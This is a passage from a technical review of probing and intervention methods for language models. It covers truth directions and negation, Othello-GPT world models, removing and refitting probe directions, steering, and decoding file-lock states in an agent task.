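| Counting | Number of cities in a country, from a list of five | Late layers, AUROC about 0.8 | 1.1% |
| Counting | Numbers for two countries, from a list of six | Late layers | 1.1% |
| Arithmetic | One operation | Late layers, AUROC about 0.65 at layer 12 | 1.0% |
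| Arithmetic | Two operations | Late layers | 0.7% |
| Arithmetic | Three operations | Late layers | 0.5% |

Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth emerges in earlier layers when the model only has to recall facts, and in later layers when it has to compute and store intermediate results. This fits other research that places arithmetic in the middle and late layers. However, they acknowledge that the harder statements are also longer. They also trained every probe for 1,000 steps with the same weight penalty and without rescaling the activations. Activations tend to grow with depth, so some of the late rise in accuracy could come from the probes being easier to train there.

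In the counting tasks, probes were almost perfect for lists of two cities, but their AUROC dropped abruptly at three and fell little further at four or five. Poulis and colleagues suggest that with two cities, the model checks each city separately instead of counting.

The model may not have to combine the two checks, because a linear probe can do that. In the example for this task, the statement is that exactly two of the two cities listed are in France. If the stated number is always two and the activation contains a separate signal for each city, the probe can add the signals and set a high threshold. The same method works for two facts joined by "and". With longer lists, the stated number varies and the statement is true only if the count equals it. No single threshold on the sum of the signals can test whether they are equal, so the model has to make the comparison. The early success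 on two-city lists is therefore weak evidence that the model has computed whether the whole statement is true.

Transfer between tasks gives better evidence. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on three factual tasks, one of which consists of negated sentences. The probe must have scored at least about 0.88 on the negated sentences, even if it was perfect on the other two tasks. A probe that detected only whether an answer fits what came before it would have ranked false negated sentences above true ones. At this depth, the model seems to represent something more general than association.

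A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Transfer to the harder counting tasks was poor in all four models.

### Why early probes reverse on negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, first reported that truth probes fail on negation. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trains small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic absent from the training data, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in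 the training data but not in general.

For the city sentences, an obvious candidate is the match between city and country, which Marks and Tegmark call close association.

| Sentence | City and country match | Negated | Truth | Output of a probe that reads only the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | No | True | True |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | False | False |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | Yes | False | True |
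| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes | True | False |

A probe that reads only the match classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Poulis and colleagues found this pattern between layers 4 and 10.

The table also shows why success on both kinds of sentence is informative. If the activations contained only separate linear signals for match and negation, the true sentences would be at opposite corners of a square, like the cases in Jayabahu's game, and no linear probe could classify all four corners correctly. So if one direction separates true from false sentences of both kinds, the network must already have combined the two signals.

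Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described the activations with two directions. They used statements on six topics, each in affirmative and negated form, and approximated the activation at the final full stop as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset. The truth label τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the polarity p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, true affirmative statements lie further forward than false ones, but with negated statements the order is reversed.

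A general direction and a polarity-sensitive direction were fitted by least squares at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and tested on a topic left out of the fitting. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements well. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on affirmative statements but had near-zero accuracy on negated ones.

The product τp is +1 in the first and third rows of the table and −1 in the other two, so it equals the match for these sentences. All the affirmative sentences have the same polarity, so polarity alone could not separate the true ones from the false ones. The statement by Poulis and colleagues that early probes "primarily capture sentence polarity" therefore can't be literally right.

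The two-direction formula predicts when a probe will reverse. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements has a direction proportional to t_G + t_P. The averages of the true and false negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). Along the probe's direction, the gap between them is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe ranks negated statements in reverse if t_P is longer than t_G, and correctly if t_G is longer. If the two are equally long, it doesn't separate negated statements on average.

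Truth-related variance is the variation between the average activations of true and false statements. Poulis and colleagues measured the share of it that each direction explained. If the two directions are roughly perpendicular, these shares are approximately proportional to the squared lengths.

| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Share for t_G | Share for t_P | Predicted ranking of negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
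| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | Reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | No separation |
| 16 | larger than t_P | smaller than t_G | Correct |

The predictions fit the results well, even though Poulis and colleagues used logistic probes, which need not follow the formula exactly. Their probes reversed between layers 4 and 10 and transferred correctly in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues found that a direction trained on affirmative statements at layer 12 of a closely related model failed to separate the negated ones.

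Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to the spread within each group. But this measure is high whether match or truth causes the separation, so it can select a layer where the two are equally strong. Poulis and colleagues also found that the measure peaked at different layers for different tasks. They regard the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

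Cosine similarities between probe directions from different layers support the idea of a transition. For the factual tasks and the two-city lists, directions from early layers differed from one another, while those from later layers were more alike, with a sharp change in the middle of the model. The directions converged less for the harder counting tasks and arithmetic.

The match explanation fits these data, but the data can't confirm it, because match always equals truth multiplied by polarity and likelihood follows much the same pattern. Statements comparing two numbers separated along t_G but not along t_P. This makes sense if t_P reflects association, since the numbers in a true comparison are not especially closely associated. A sentence such as "Paris is outside France" would test this more directly, because it is false and contains no "not", but joins two closely associated names.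 If early probes scored such sentences as true, that would favour association over a feature tied to the word "not".

### Early accuracy as factual recall

The early layers capture more than the surface features that Poulis and colleagues attribute to them. Because the cities data are balanced, the model or its embeddings must supply the knowledge of which pairs are correct. The early probe is therefore reasonable evidence that a model associates Paris with France by layer 4, but this association should not be mistaken for the truth of the whole sentence.

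A truth direction could also develop naturally when a model learns to predict text, as it did in Ravfogel and colleagues' small network. In their artificial data, each example contained two statements. With probability ρ both were true, and otherwise both had random attributes. With many possible attributes, a network that knew which case applied could reduce its average loss on the second attribute by

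H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The entropy of the true/false label is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even then, the network learned to separate true from false examples. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, while the linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500. The separation still appeared when 99.9% of examples were true, but not when all of them were.

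Their evidence that false statements also cluster together in real text is mixed. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels mark events that an article presents as not having happened, such as a cancelled strike, so the statements about them may be true. Llama-3-8B's behaviour is more relevant. It gave the correct word about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones.

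Ravfogel and colleagues also tested saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. The probe predicted whether the surrounding context was true.

| Training step | Facts for which the correct word ranked first | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The probe improved along with factual recall, without the clear delay seen in the small network. An untrained model should score about 0.5, so the 0.38 at step 0 suggests that these scores are fairly noisy, but the overall rise is much larger than that deviation.

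These experiments show that ordinary prediction can produce a direction that separates true from false statements. But the artificial statements contain no negation, so a statement is true exactly when its subject and attribute match. The small network may therefore have learned the equivalent of t_P. The experiments don't explain how a model comes to represent truth in the general sense of t_G.

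### Instructions and the word "Answer"

How probe accuracy changes across layers also depends on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that first ask whether the statement is correct and end with "Answer:". The added instructions delayed the rise in accuracy on some tasks, most strongly for the two-city lists, and sometimes lowered the peak. For the factual tasks, the truth directions with and without the instructions were almost at right angles to each other.

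When probes trained on bare statements were applied to prompts with the instruction, their scores for single-city sentences dropped sharply at some layers. Scores for the counting tasks were much lower throughout. Arithmetic probes lost only some of their accuracy.

They also tested several control prompts to find out what caused the change in direction.

| Text before the statement | Text after it | Similarity to the direction for bare statements |
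|---|---|---|
| A question about correctness | "Answer:" | Low in early and middle layers |
| A question about correctness | "Answer." | Almost the same as with the colon |
| A question about correctness | Nothing | High |
| An instruction to read the sentence | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with the question |
| Four unrelated words | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with the question |

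The second row rules out the final punctuation mark as the cause. The other rows suggest that the word "Answer" causes much of the change, because the question had little effect without it, while irrelevant text followed by "Answer:" had a considerable effect. Adding the word moves the probed position from the end of the statement to the point where the model is about to reply.

The question appears to matter for transfer. When the prompt included instructions to assess the statement, the one-operation probe's mean AUROC on the factual tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.00, and the two-operation probe, which had transferred only weakly, reached 0.96. Transfer with the unrelated words or the instruction to read was about the same as for bare statements. In the Gemma models, the improvement was clearer for probes trained on counting.

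Poulis and colleagues suggest that the instructions may partly align the truth directions of different tasks. But a probe at "Answer:" might instead detect the model's upcoming reply. That reply would be a word such as "yes" or "true" whether the statement is about cities or sums, so probes would transfer well even if the model represented the two kinds of truth differently. Comparing the probes with the model's actual replies, especially the wrong ones, would help distinguish these explanations, but Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's output.

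### Confounds in the last layers

Probing deeper layers does not reliably avoid confounds. The reversal on negated sentences disappears in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, but Levinstein and Herrmann's probes still failed on negation at layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA-30B, which has 60 layers.

| Training data | Test data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other topics, affirmative | Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
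| Other topics, affirmative | Negated scientific facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| All topics, affirmative, plus negated statements about companies | Negated scientific facts | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |

The probes in the last row were trained on the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements on another topic, yet they did only slightly better than chance.

Several differences in method could explain the contrast with Poulis and colleagues' results. Levinstein and Herrmann used an older model, more varied statements and neural-network probes. They also read the last word instead of the full stop, although their initial tests suggested that this made little difference. Whatever the cause, the depth at which one probe begins to distinguish truth from match can't be assumed to hold for other models and datasets.

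Changing the training data had a larger effect in Bürger and colleagues' experiments. They built a classifier from t_G and a separate direction for polarity, and compared it with logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements. Logistic regression was just as accurate on new topics (94.5%, against 93.9% for their classifier), so the mixed data were enough to solve most of the negation problem at layer 12. Their classifier did better on statements joined by "and" or "or" (75.1% against 70.2%) and at distinguishing lies from truthful replies in role-play scenarios (95% against 79%).

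In a later role-play study, with Bürger as one of two lead authors, von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses reviewed by people. They concluded that current lie-detection probes are "far from reliable" and called for training data in which truth does not vary with other concepts.

Information about wording can remain available to the end of a model. Li and Subramani also probed for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. In English, linear probes were about 90% to 100% accurate at nearly every depth, with selectivity between 0.4 and 0.6. Li and Subramani probed each word at its own position, so this doesn't show that the last token keeps such details. Devbunova's probes used the last token and classified rewritten messages by format at every tested layer, from 8 to 31.

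Format plausibly persists at that position because a model that discarded it early would have trouble replying in the right form. The last token's vector in the final layer determines the model's next word, and a multiple-choice question calls for a letter, while a plain question calls for a word or sentence.

Experimenters can make a layer plot more informative by adding a second curve for examples in which the suspected confound is reversed. For the city probes at layer 7, the ordinary curve would be close to 1 and the curve for negated sentences close to 0. By the middle layers, both would be high. Experimenters should use both curves to choose the layer, on data kept separate from the final test. They should not read much into the exact position of a peak, because Noël found that it can move a long way when the test prompts are resampled.

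## Testing whether the model uses the decoded state

An agent's actions can be inconsistent with a state even when a probe reads that state correctly. Testing whether a model uses a decoded state requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes an activation partway through the model and checks whether the output changes as the altered state requires. Emami and colleagues did not do this for their planning predicates.

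### Shifting a direction and removing it

The usual intervention shifts the activation along the probe's direction:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save the activation h at the probed layer and token.
2. Write down what the model should output if the state were different.
3. Replace h with h′ = h + αŵ, where ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1 and α sets the size and sign of the shift.
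4. Run the remaining layers on the new activation.
5. Compare the output with the one from step 2.
6. Repeat with random directions and the same α.

Step 2 matters because almost any large shift in the activations changes the output. Only a change that matches the altered state supports the claim that the model uses the decoded state.

Removing a direction answers a different question, whether the model can do without it. The new activation is

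h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

In a made-up example, the first coordinate of a model's activation is near 3 for true statements and near −3 for false ones. If the model uses this coordinate, it should answer "false" after we shift the activation (3, 4) by −6 along it, giving (−3, 4). Its accuracy should also drop if we set the coordinate to 0, giving (0, 4), which indicates neither true nor false.

Zero is neutral only because the two groups lie on either side of it. If true statements were near 5 and false ones near 3, setting the coordinate to zero would push the model strongly towards "false". Setting it to its average value, 4, avoids this.

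### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known intervention of this kind involves the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. The list of moves therefore determines the board, but working out the board requires tracking every flip.

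In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token named the square of one move, and the network was not given the rules or the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

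Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly less often than linear probes on an untrained network. Small neural networks used as probes did far better, so they concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes became almost perfectly accurate.

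| Labels | Probe | Lowest error, untrained network | Lowest error, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Black, white, empty | Neural network | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 63.0% | 0.4% |

Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

mine or yours = c × p

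If the network encodes the product of disc colour and whose turn it is along one direction, the direction for "black" reverses after every move. A linear probe for colour then fails because it can't multiply the two factors, just as it can't combine match and negation into truth, while a neural-network probe can do the multiplication. Legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own, so the network has little need for colour. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong labels.

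The 63.0% error rate in the last row is a poor baseline. Always choosing the most likely state for each square is wrong only 38.2% of the time, so a properly trained probe should do at least that well on any network. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides a better baseline, a linear classifier that is given the squares the players have taken but not the flips. With colour labels, its accuracy was about 0.76, and adding Othello-GPT's activations didn't improve it. With mine/yours labels, its accuracy was about 0.80, and adding the activations raised it by 0.18. The mine/yours probe therefore detects the results of flips, which the colour probe does not.

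### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether Othello-GPT used the board, Li and colleagues changed one disc in its activations. They adjusted the last token's activation in small steps until the neural-network probe reported the new board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's loss when the target board is treated as the correct answer. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth through the last. In one example, a change made at a single layer disappeared at the next, probably because attention brought back information from earlier tokens.

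Instead of these steps, Nanda and colleagues added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" once at each layer. Both studies compared the network's N most likely moves with the N legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out.

| Change to the board | Average errors without intervention | Average errors with intervention |
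|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, stepwise adjustment | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc, adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square, adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc after move 30, adding a direction | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Every illegal move among the top N displaces a legal one, so each mistake counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 errors per board means that at least 95% of the altered boards produced no mistake. This is strong evidence that the model uses the decoded state, because each altered board requires its own set of moves. Memorised games are also an unlikely explanation for the results on unreachable boards, since no legal game produces those boards.

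The network may not always need its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. Flipping a disc in the representation still changed the predictions, so the network seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

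Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for neurons that compute legal moves from the board state. They fitted decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the board, which worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They then switched off the neurons associated with one line of discs that can make a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that line made it legal, compared with 8% of positions where a different line did. The effect is specific to that line, but other neurons must also contribute.

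### Decodable boards that do not affect the output

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, intervened at one layer at a time. They took a game with two possible next moves, played the second, and changed the activation so that the probe decoded the board as it would have been after the first. If the network used the board at that layer, its predictions should have resembled those it makes after the first move.

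In an eight-layer network, this worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate. It failed altogether in one-layer networks. Such a network chose legal moves about 95% of the time even with a single attention head, and probes on a first layer were about 91% accurate. A four-layer network gave results similar to those from the eight-layer one.

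Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the one-layer network encodes the board but doesn't use it. A likely alternative is that the intervention came too late. After the only layer, only a rescaling and a linear map to the move scores remain. Whether a move is legal depends on a combination of squares, which a linear map can't compute, so changing the board at that point could hardly produce the right moves. The network might still use the board inside the layer, so a better test would be to intervene after attention has gathered the earlier moves and before the MLP processes them.

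*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the Othello work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven made fewer than 0.1% illegal moves. Yuan and Søgaard then learned a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, which gave cosine similarities of 69% to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence than probes provide that the models learned the board.

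The alignment between the models is not evidence that they use a board state, because the comparison involved neither decoding the board nor intervening on it. The models had also seen only 20,000 games, and models trained on that many random games made illegal moves 24–38% of the time. Two models that recorded only the list of moves might also align well, since both were given the same games.

### Removing one direction and refitting the probe

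Removing a probe's direction can leave the state stored elsewhere in the activation, as *Refit the Probe* shows. Experimenters therefore can't conclude from unchanged accuracy that the model doesn't need the state, though they often do. Suppose an activation stores a label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Removing the probe's direction sets that coordinate to zero, leaving (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe and the rest of the model can still use the second coordinate.

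The same thing happened in small four-layer networks trained to track a running state. One task was to say whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and another was to count open brackets. After the probe's direction was removed, a new probe trained on the altered activations came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the odd-or-even task, removing the direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, but since the state was still decodable, this result doesn't show whether the networks needed it.

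A large drop in accuracy can also be misleading. On the bracket task, removing the direction reduced the networks' accuracy by nearly a third, yet a new probe could still recover the count perfectly from the transformer's first layer. The network was sensitive to that direction, but the experiment did not show how it would perform without the count.

The paper's alternative is to fit a probe, remove its direction, refit, and continue until no linear probe beats chance or a fixed limit is reached. The control removes the same number of random directions. In the transformers, the share of above-chance accuracy lost was as follows:

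| Task | Layer | Directions removed, of 128 | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | Last | about 96 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Open brackets | First | 32 | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Open brackets | First | 100 | 93.2% | 58.6% |

The first row is less informative than it looks because the decoded state is also the answer to the task. Removing everything in the last layer that linearly predicts the state leaves little for the output to use. The bracket result at 32 directions is stronger evidence because three more layers follow the removal. At 100 directions, even removing random ones does serious damage.

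There are as many random directions as probe directions, but the random ones may account for much less of the variance in the activations. For single directions, the paper also tested random directions with similar variance, and these caused almost no loss. The same control would be useful for larger sets of directions.

In one odd-or-even network, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance accuracy without hurting the network's performance. Such a result can show that a network doesn't need a linearly decodable state at that layer. The network may still have used a nonlinear copy, since the method removes only what linear probes can detect. In larger pretrained models, the removal was usually incomplete, and new probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs.

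The layer where the probe was most accurate was also a poor one for detecting the effects of an intervention. In Pythia-160M, a small language model fine-tuned on the bracket task, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. Experiments should therefore test several layers. The probe and the intervention must also act on the same vector. They may not at the last layer, because some software returns that layer's activations only after a final rescaling.

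### The best direction for a probe is not the best one to shift

A weak effect can also mean that the experimenter shifted the activation along the wrong direction. As the example with city size showed, logistic regression can tilt away from the direction in which truth varies. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the consequences in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used a family of directions

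w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that cancels interfering variation, and as λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ.

Larger shifts usually have larger effects, so a fair comparison has to control for size. Sadeghi and Becker scaled the shift along each direction so that each changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, they measured how much a shift raised the probability of a true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they compared the probabilities of positive and negative words.

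The probes worked best, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, when λ was close to τ, the average variance per coordinate within the classes. The difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The most effective shifts used a λ of 10τ to 316τ, which gives directions much closer to the difference of means.

The probe and the intervention used different texts in these experiments. For example, the sentiment probe used the first 120 words of a review, while the intervention acted on the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the experiment with matching texts. The table gives the effect of each shift relative to the difference of means, across the three models.

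| Concept | Texts | Shift with λ = τ | Best shift, chosen on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Different | 21–64% | 101–110% |
| Truthfulness | Matching | 19–130% | 104–187% |
| Sentiment | Different | 76–100% | 127–156% |
| Sentiment | Matching | 22–54% | 99–131% |

When the texts matched, the most effective shifts were still closer to the difference of means than the best probes were, for both concepts in all three models. But the advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The sentiment control also shortened the text used to find the directions, so this change can't be attributed to matching alone. The 130% and 187% figures both come from Gemma, where the new truthfulness prompt cut the effect of the difference of means by about two-thirds, making any other direction look better by comparison.

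Before concluding that a model ignores a state, an experimenter should therefore also try the difference of means, computed on the same kind of text and at the same token as the intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives a related warning about interpreting a probe's weights. It splits activations into many learned features and finds that the features the probe weights most heavily are often not the ones the model's true-or-false answer is most sensitive to.

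### Activations the model never produces

A shifted activation may be unlike anything the model produces on real text. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to show that even swapping coordinates between real activations can produce unnatural ones, and measures this divergence for three common kinds of intervention.

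The departure from normal activations is harmless if later layers ignore it. But it can mislead if it activates a pathway that real text never does, and that pathway happens to produce the expected answer. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in pretrained language models, where they stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that changing it gives the desired output. When the planted pathways were visible to the search, 81–100% of its successes on a task about gender came mainly from them.

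Liu's result doesn't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models. A linear probe is also less prone to this problem, because the experimenter fits it to labels rather than to the intervention's effect. Choosing the layer and strength of the intervention by that effect brings back some of the risk, so the experimenter needs to make those choices on data separate from the test data.

The first control is to compare shifted activations with natural ones, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did for Gemma 3. The altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, and the ratio between the lengths of natural activations at the same position was mostly 0.90 to 1.11. The altered activations also had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, but this is only weak evidence that they remained natural, since natural activations usually had a similarity of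 at least 0.997 to one another. The paper's other control is more convincing. Interventions at the next token moved the activations about as far from their natural values but affected the model's stated confidence very differently, so the disruption alone can't explain the result.

Another option is to replace the whole activation with one from a matched prompt with a different state. The new vector is natural on its own, although it may not fit the activations at other tokens. Liu's test holds later units within the range they show in natural runs with the same output and measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. A large loss suggests that the intervention acted through a hidden pathway.

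### Directions that change behaviour for another reason

Even natural-looking shifts can have effects unrelated to the named state. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards the concept "unknown" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so the "unknown" direction had an effect beyond that side effect.

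Steering also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the wrong answers to questions that the models sometimes got right. Random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so these corrections don't show that the models had recovered the facts. The answers were probably so close to a tie that steering in any direction could change them.

Shifting activations along random directions can't rule out that a related feature, such as text probability in Marks and Tegmark's Spanish sentences, explains the effect. Researchers can test for this by also shifting along a direction for the suspected confound and by using prompts where the state and the confound require different outputs.

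Intervening along a probe direction can work even if the model uses a different direction. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello variants with different rules. Probe directions from the standard game changed the represented board in a variant almost as well as the variant's own directions did, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar.

Interventions are most informative when the altered state predicts several different outputs. A shift that changes the model's answer from "false" to "true" might only make the word "true" more likely, without changing the represented truth value. Also asking "Is this statement false?" would help to distinguish these explanations, because a change in the represented truth value should make the model answer "no", while a general push towards agreement would make it answer "yes".

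## A worked case of decoding whether a file is locked

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studies how written reasoning helps an agent whose correct action depends on a changing set of locked files. It combines probes with a text-only baseline, matched prompts and interventions, so it illustrates almost the whole assessment for one decoded state. The agents were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and most of the probe results are for Qwen3-8B.

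### A lock that changes without a stated value

The agent types commands into a small file system that contains three log files and a file called report.txt. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It has at most eight turns, with one command per turn.

The first message lists every file's lock value. After commands two, four and six, a background job picks one file at random and toggles its lock. The next message gives that file's name but not its new lock value. The agent can check one file's lock value with the command "stat", which uses a turn.

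Every message and command stays in the prompt, so the history always determines the current lock. With 1 for locked and 0 for unlocked,

current lock = (last known value + number of toggles since) mod 2

The last known value comes from the opening list, a "stat" result or the agent's own "lock" or "unlock" command. Suppose gamma.log starts locked and the job toggles it once. The file is now unlocked, although the only value given for it in the text is "locked". A program that replays the history this way recovers every file's lock state exactly.

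Many probing tasks are easier than this because the prompt includes the current state. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid world with a key and a locked door. Before the model reasoned, the probes decoded with 100% accuracy whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. But each prompt included the current grid and whether the agent had the key, so the probes could have succeeded by reading information copied from the prompt.

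### The probe against the text

Mouseli and Moayedi trained one logistic probe for each file at each layer, using episodes in which Qwen3-8B reasoned before each command. The probes read the last prompt token, before the model began reasoning for that turn. They held out 150 episodes for testing and used separate validation episodes to choose the layers.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on locked and unlocked cases. The TF-IDF word-count classifier received the same text as the model. The last-value rule returns the latest lock value in the text and ignores toggles.

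| File | Layer | Probe | Shuffled labels | TF-IDF | Last-value rule | Exact replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha.log | 16 | 0.792 | 0.504 | 0.754 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| beta.log | 4 | 0.800 | 0.465 | 0.792 | 0.788 | 1.000 |
| gamma.log | 12 | 0.762 | 0.490 | 0.751 | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| report.txt | 20 | 0.811 | 0.501 | 0.803 | 0.703 | 1.000 |
| Mean | | 0.791 | 0.490 | 0.775 | 0.760 | 1.000 |

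The probes clearly beat the shuffled labels, so they had learned something that carries over to new episodes. But their average gain over TF-IDF was only 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 3.7. For gamma.log, even the last-value rule beat the probe. Exact replay scored perfectly, so a probe that decoded an up-to-date lock state could have beaten TF-IDF by more than 20 points.

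The probe beat the last-value rule by a wide margin only for report.txt, and TF-IDF did almost as well on that file. The task requires agents to leave report.txt locked, so words about locking it may have helped both classifiers.

### A flat layer curve

Probe accuracy barely changed with depth. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) predicts different patterns for transformers that track a row of objects through a series of rearrangements. If a model applies one rearrangement per layer, the share of final orders that a probe can decode should grow in proportion to depth. If it combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then pairs of pairs, that share should double with each layer. Whether the total number of swaps is odd or even is easier to compute, and a model can do so within a fixed number of layers.

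A lock is one of these easier problems, because its state depends only on whether the number of toggles is odd or even. A model that really tracks the lock could therefore produce a flat curve by finishing the count early, but the curve should then be near 100%. Here it was flat near 79%, which is more consistent with a feature that attention can copy in an early layer, such as the last written value. However, the predictions describe ideal algorithms, and Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models on the task. A model that is only prompted may track states less cleanly.

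### What happens five turns later

The probes were 92–96% accurate just after a lock value appeared in the text, but their accuracy fell to 55–70% five turns later. The accuracy of the last-value rule fell in much the same way.

Simple arithmetic predicts such a decline for a probe that reads only written values. Each toggle affects a given file with probability 1/4. If the agent doesn't change the lock itself, the written value is still correct after n toggles with probability

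½(1 + (½)ⁿ)

This gives 75% after one toggle, 63% after two and 56% after three. Any five turns in this task include two or three toggles. If the activations represented the updated lock state, that state should not become harder to decode merely because the text had not mentioned it for a while.

The decline could also mean that the model retrieves older text less reliably. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore refitted the probes and tested them separately on files with no toggle since the last written value and files with an odd number of toggles. Averaged over the four files, the AUROC was 0.87–0.94 without a toggle, depending on the layer, and 0.54–0.61 with an odd number. The age of the text alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, although the two groups also differed in their files, turns and episodes.

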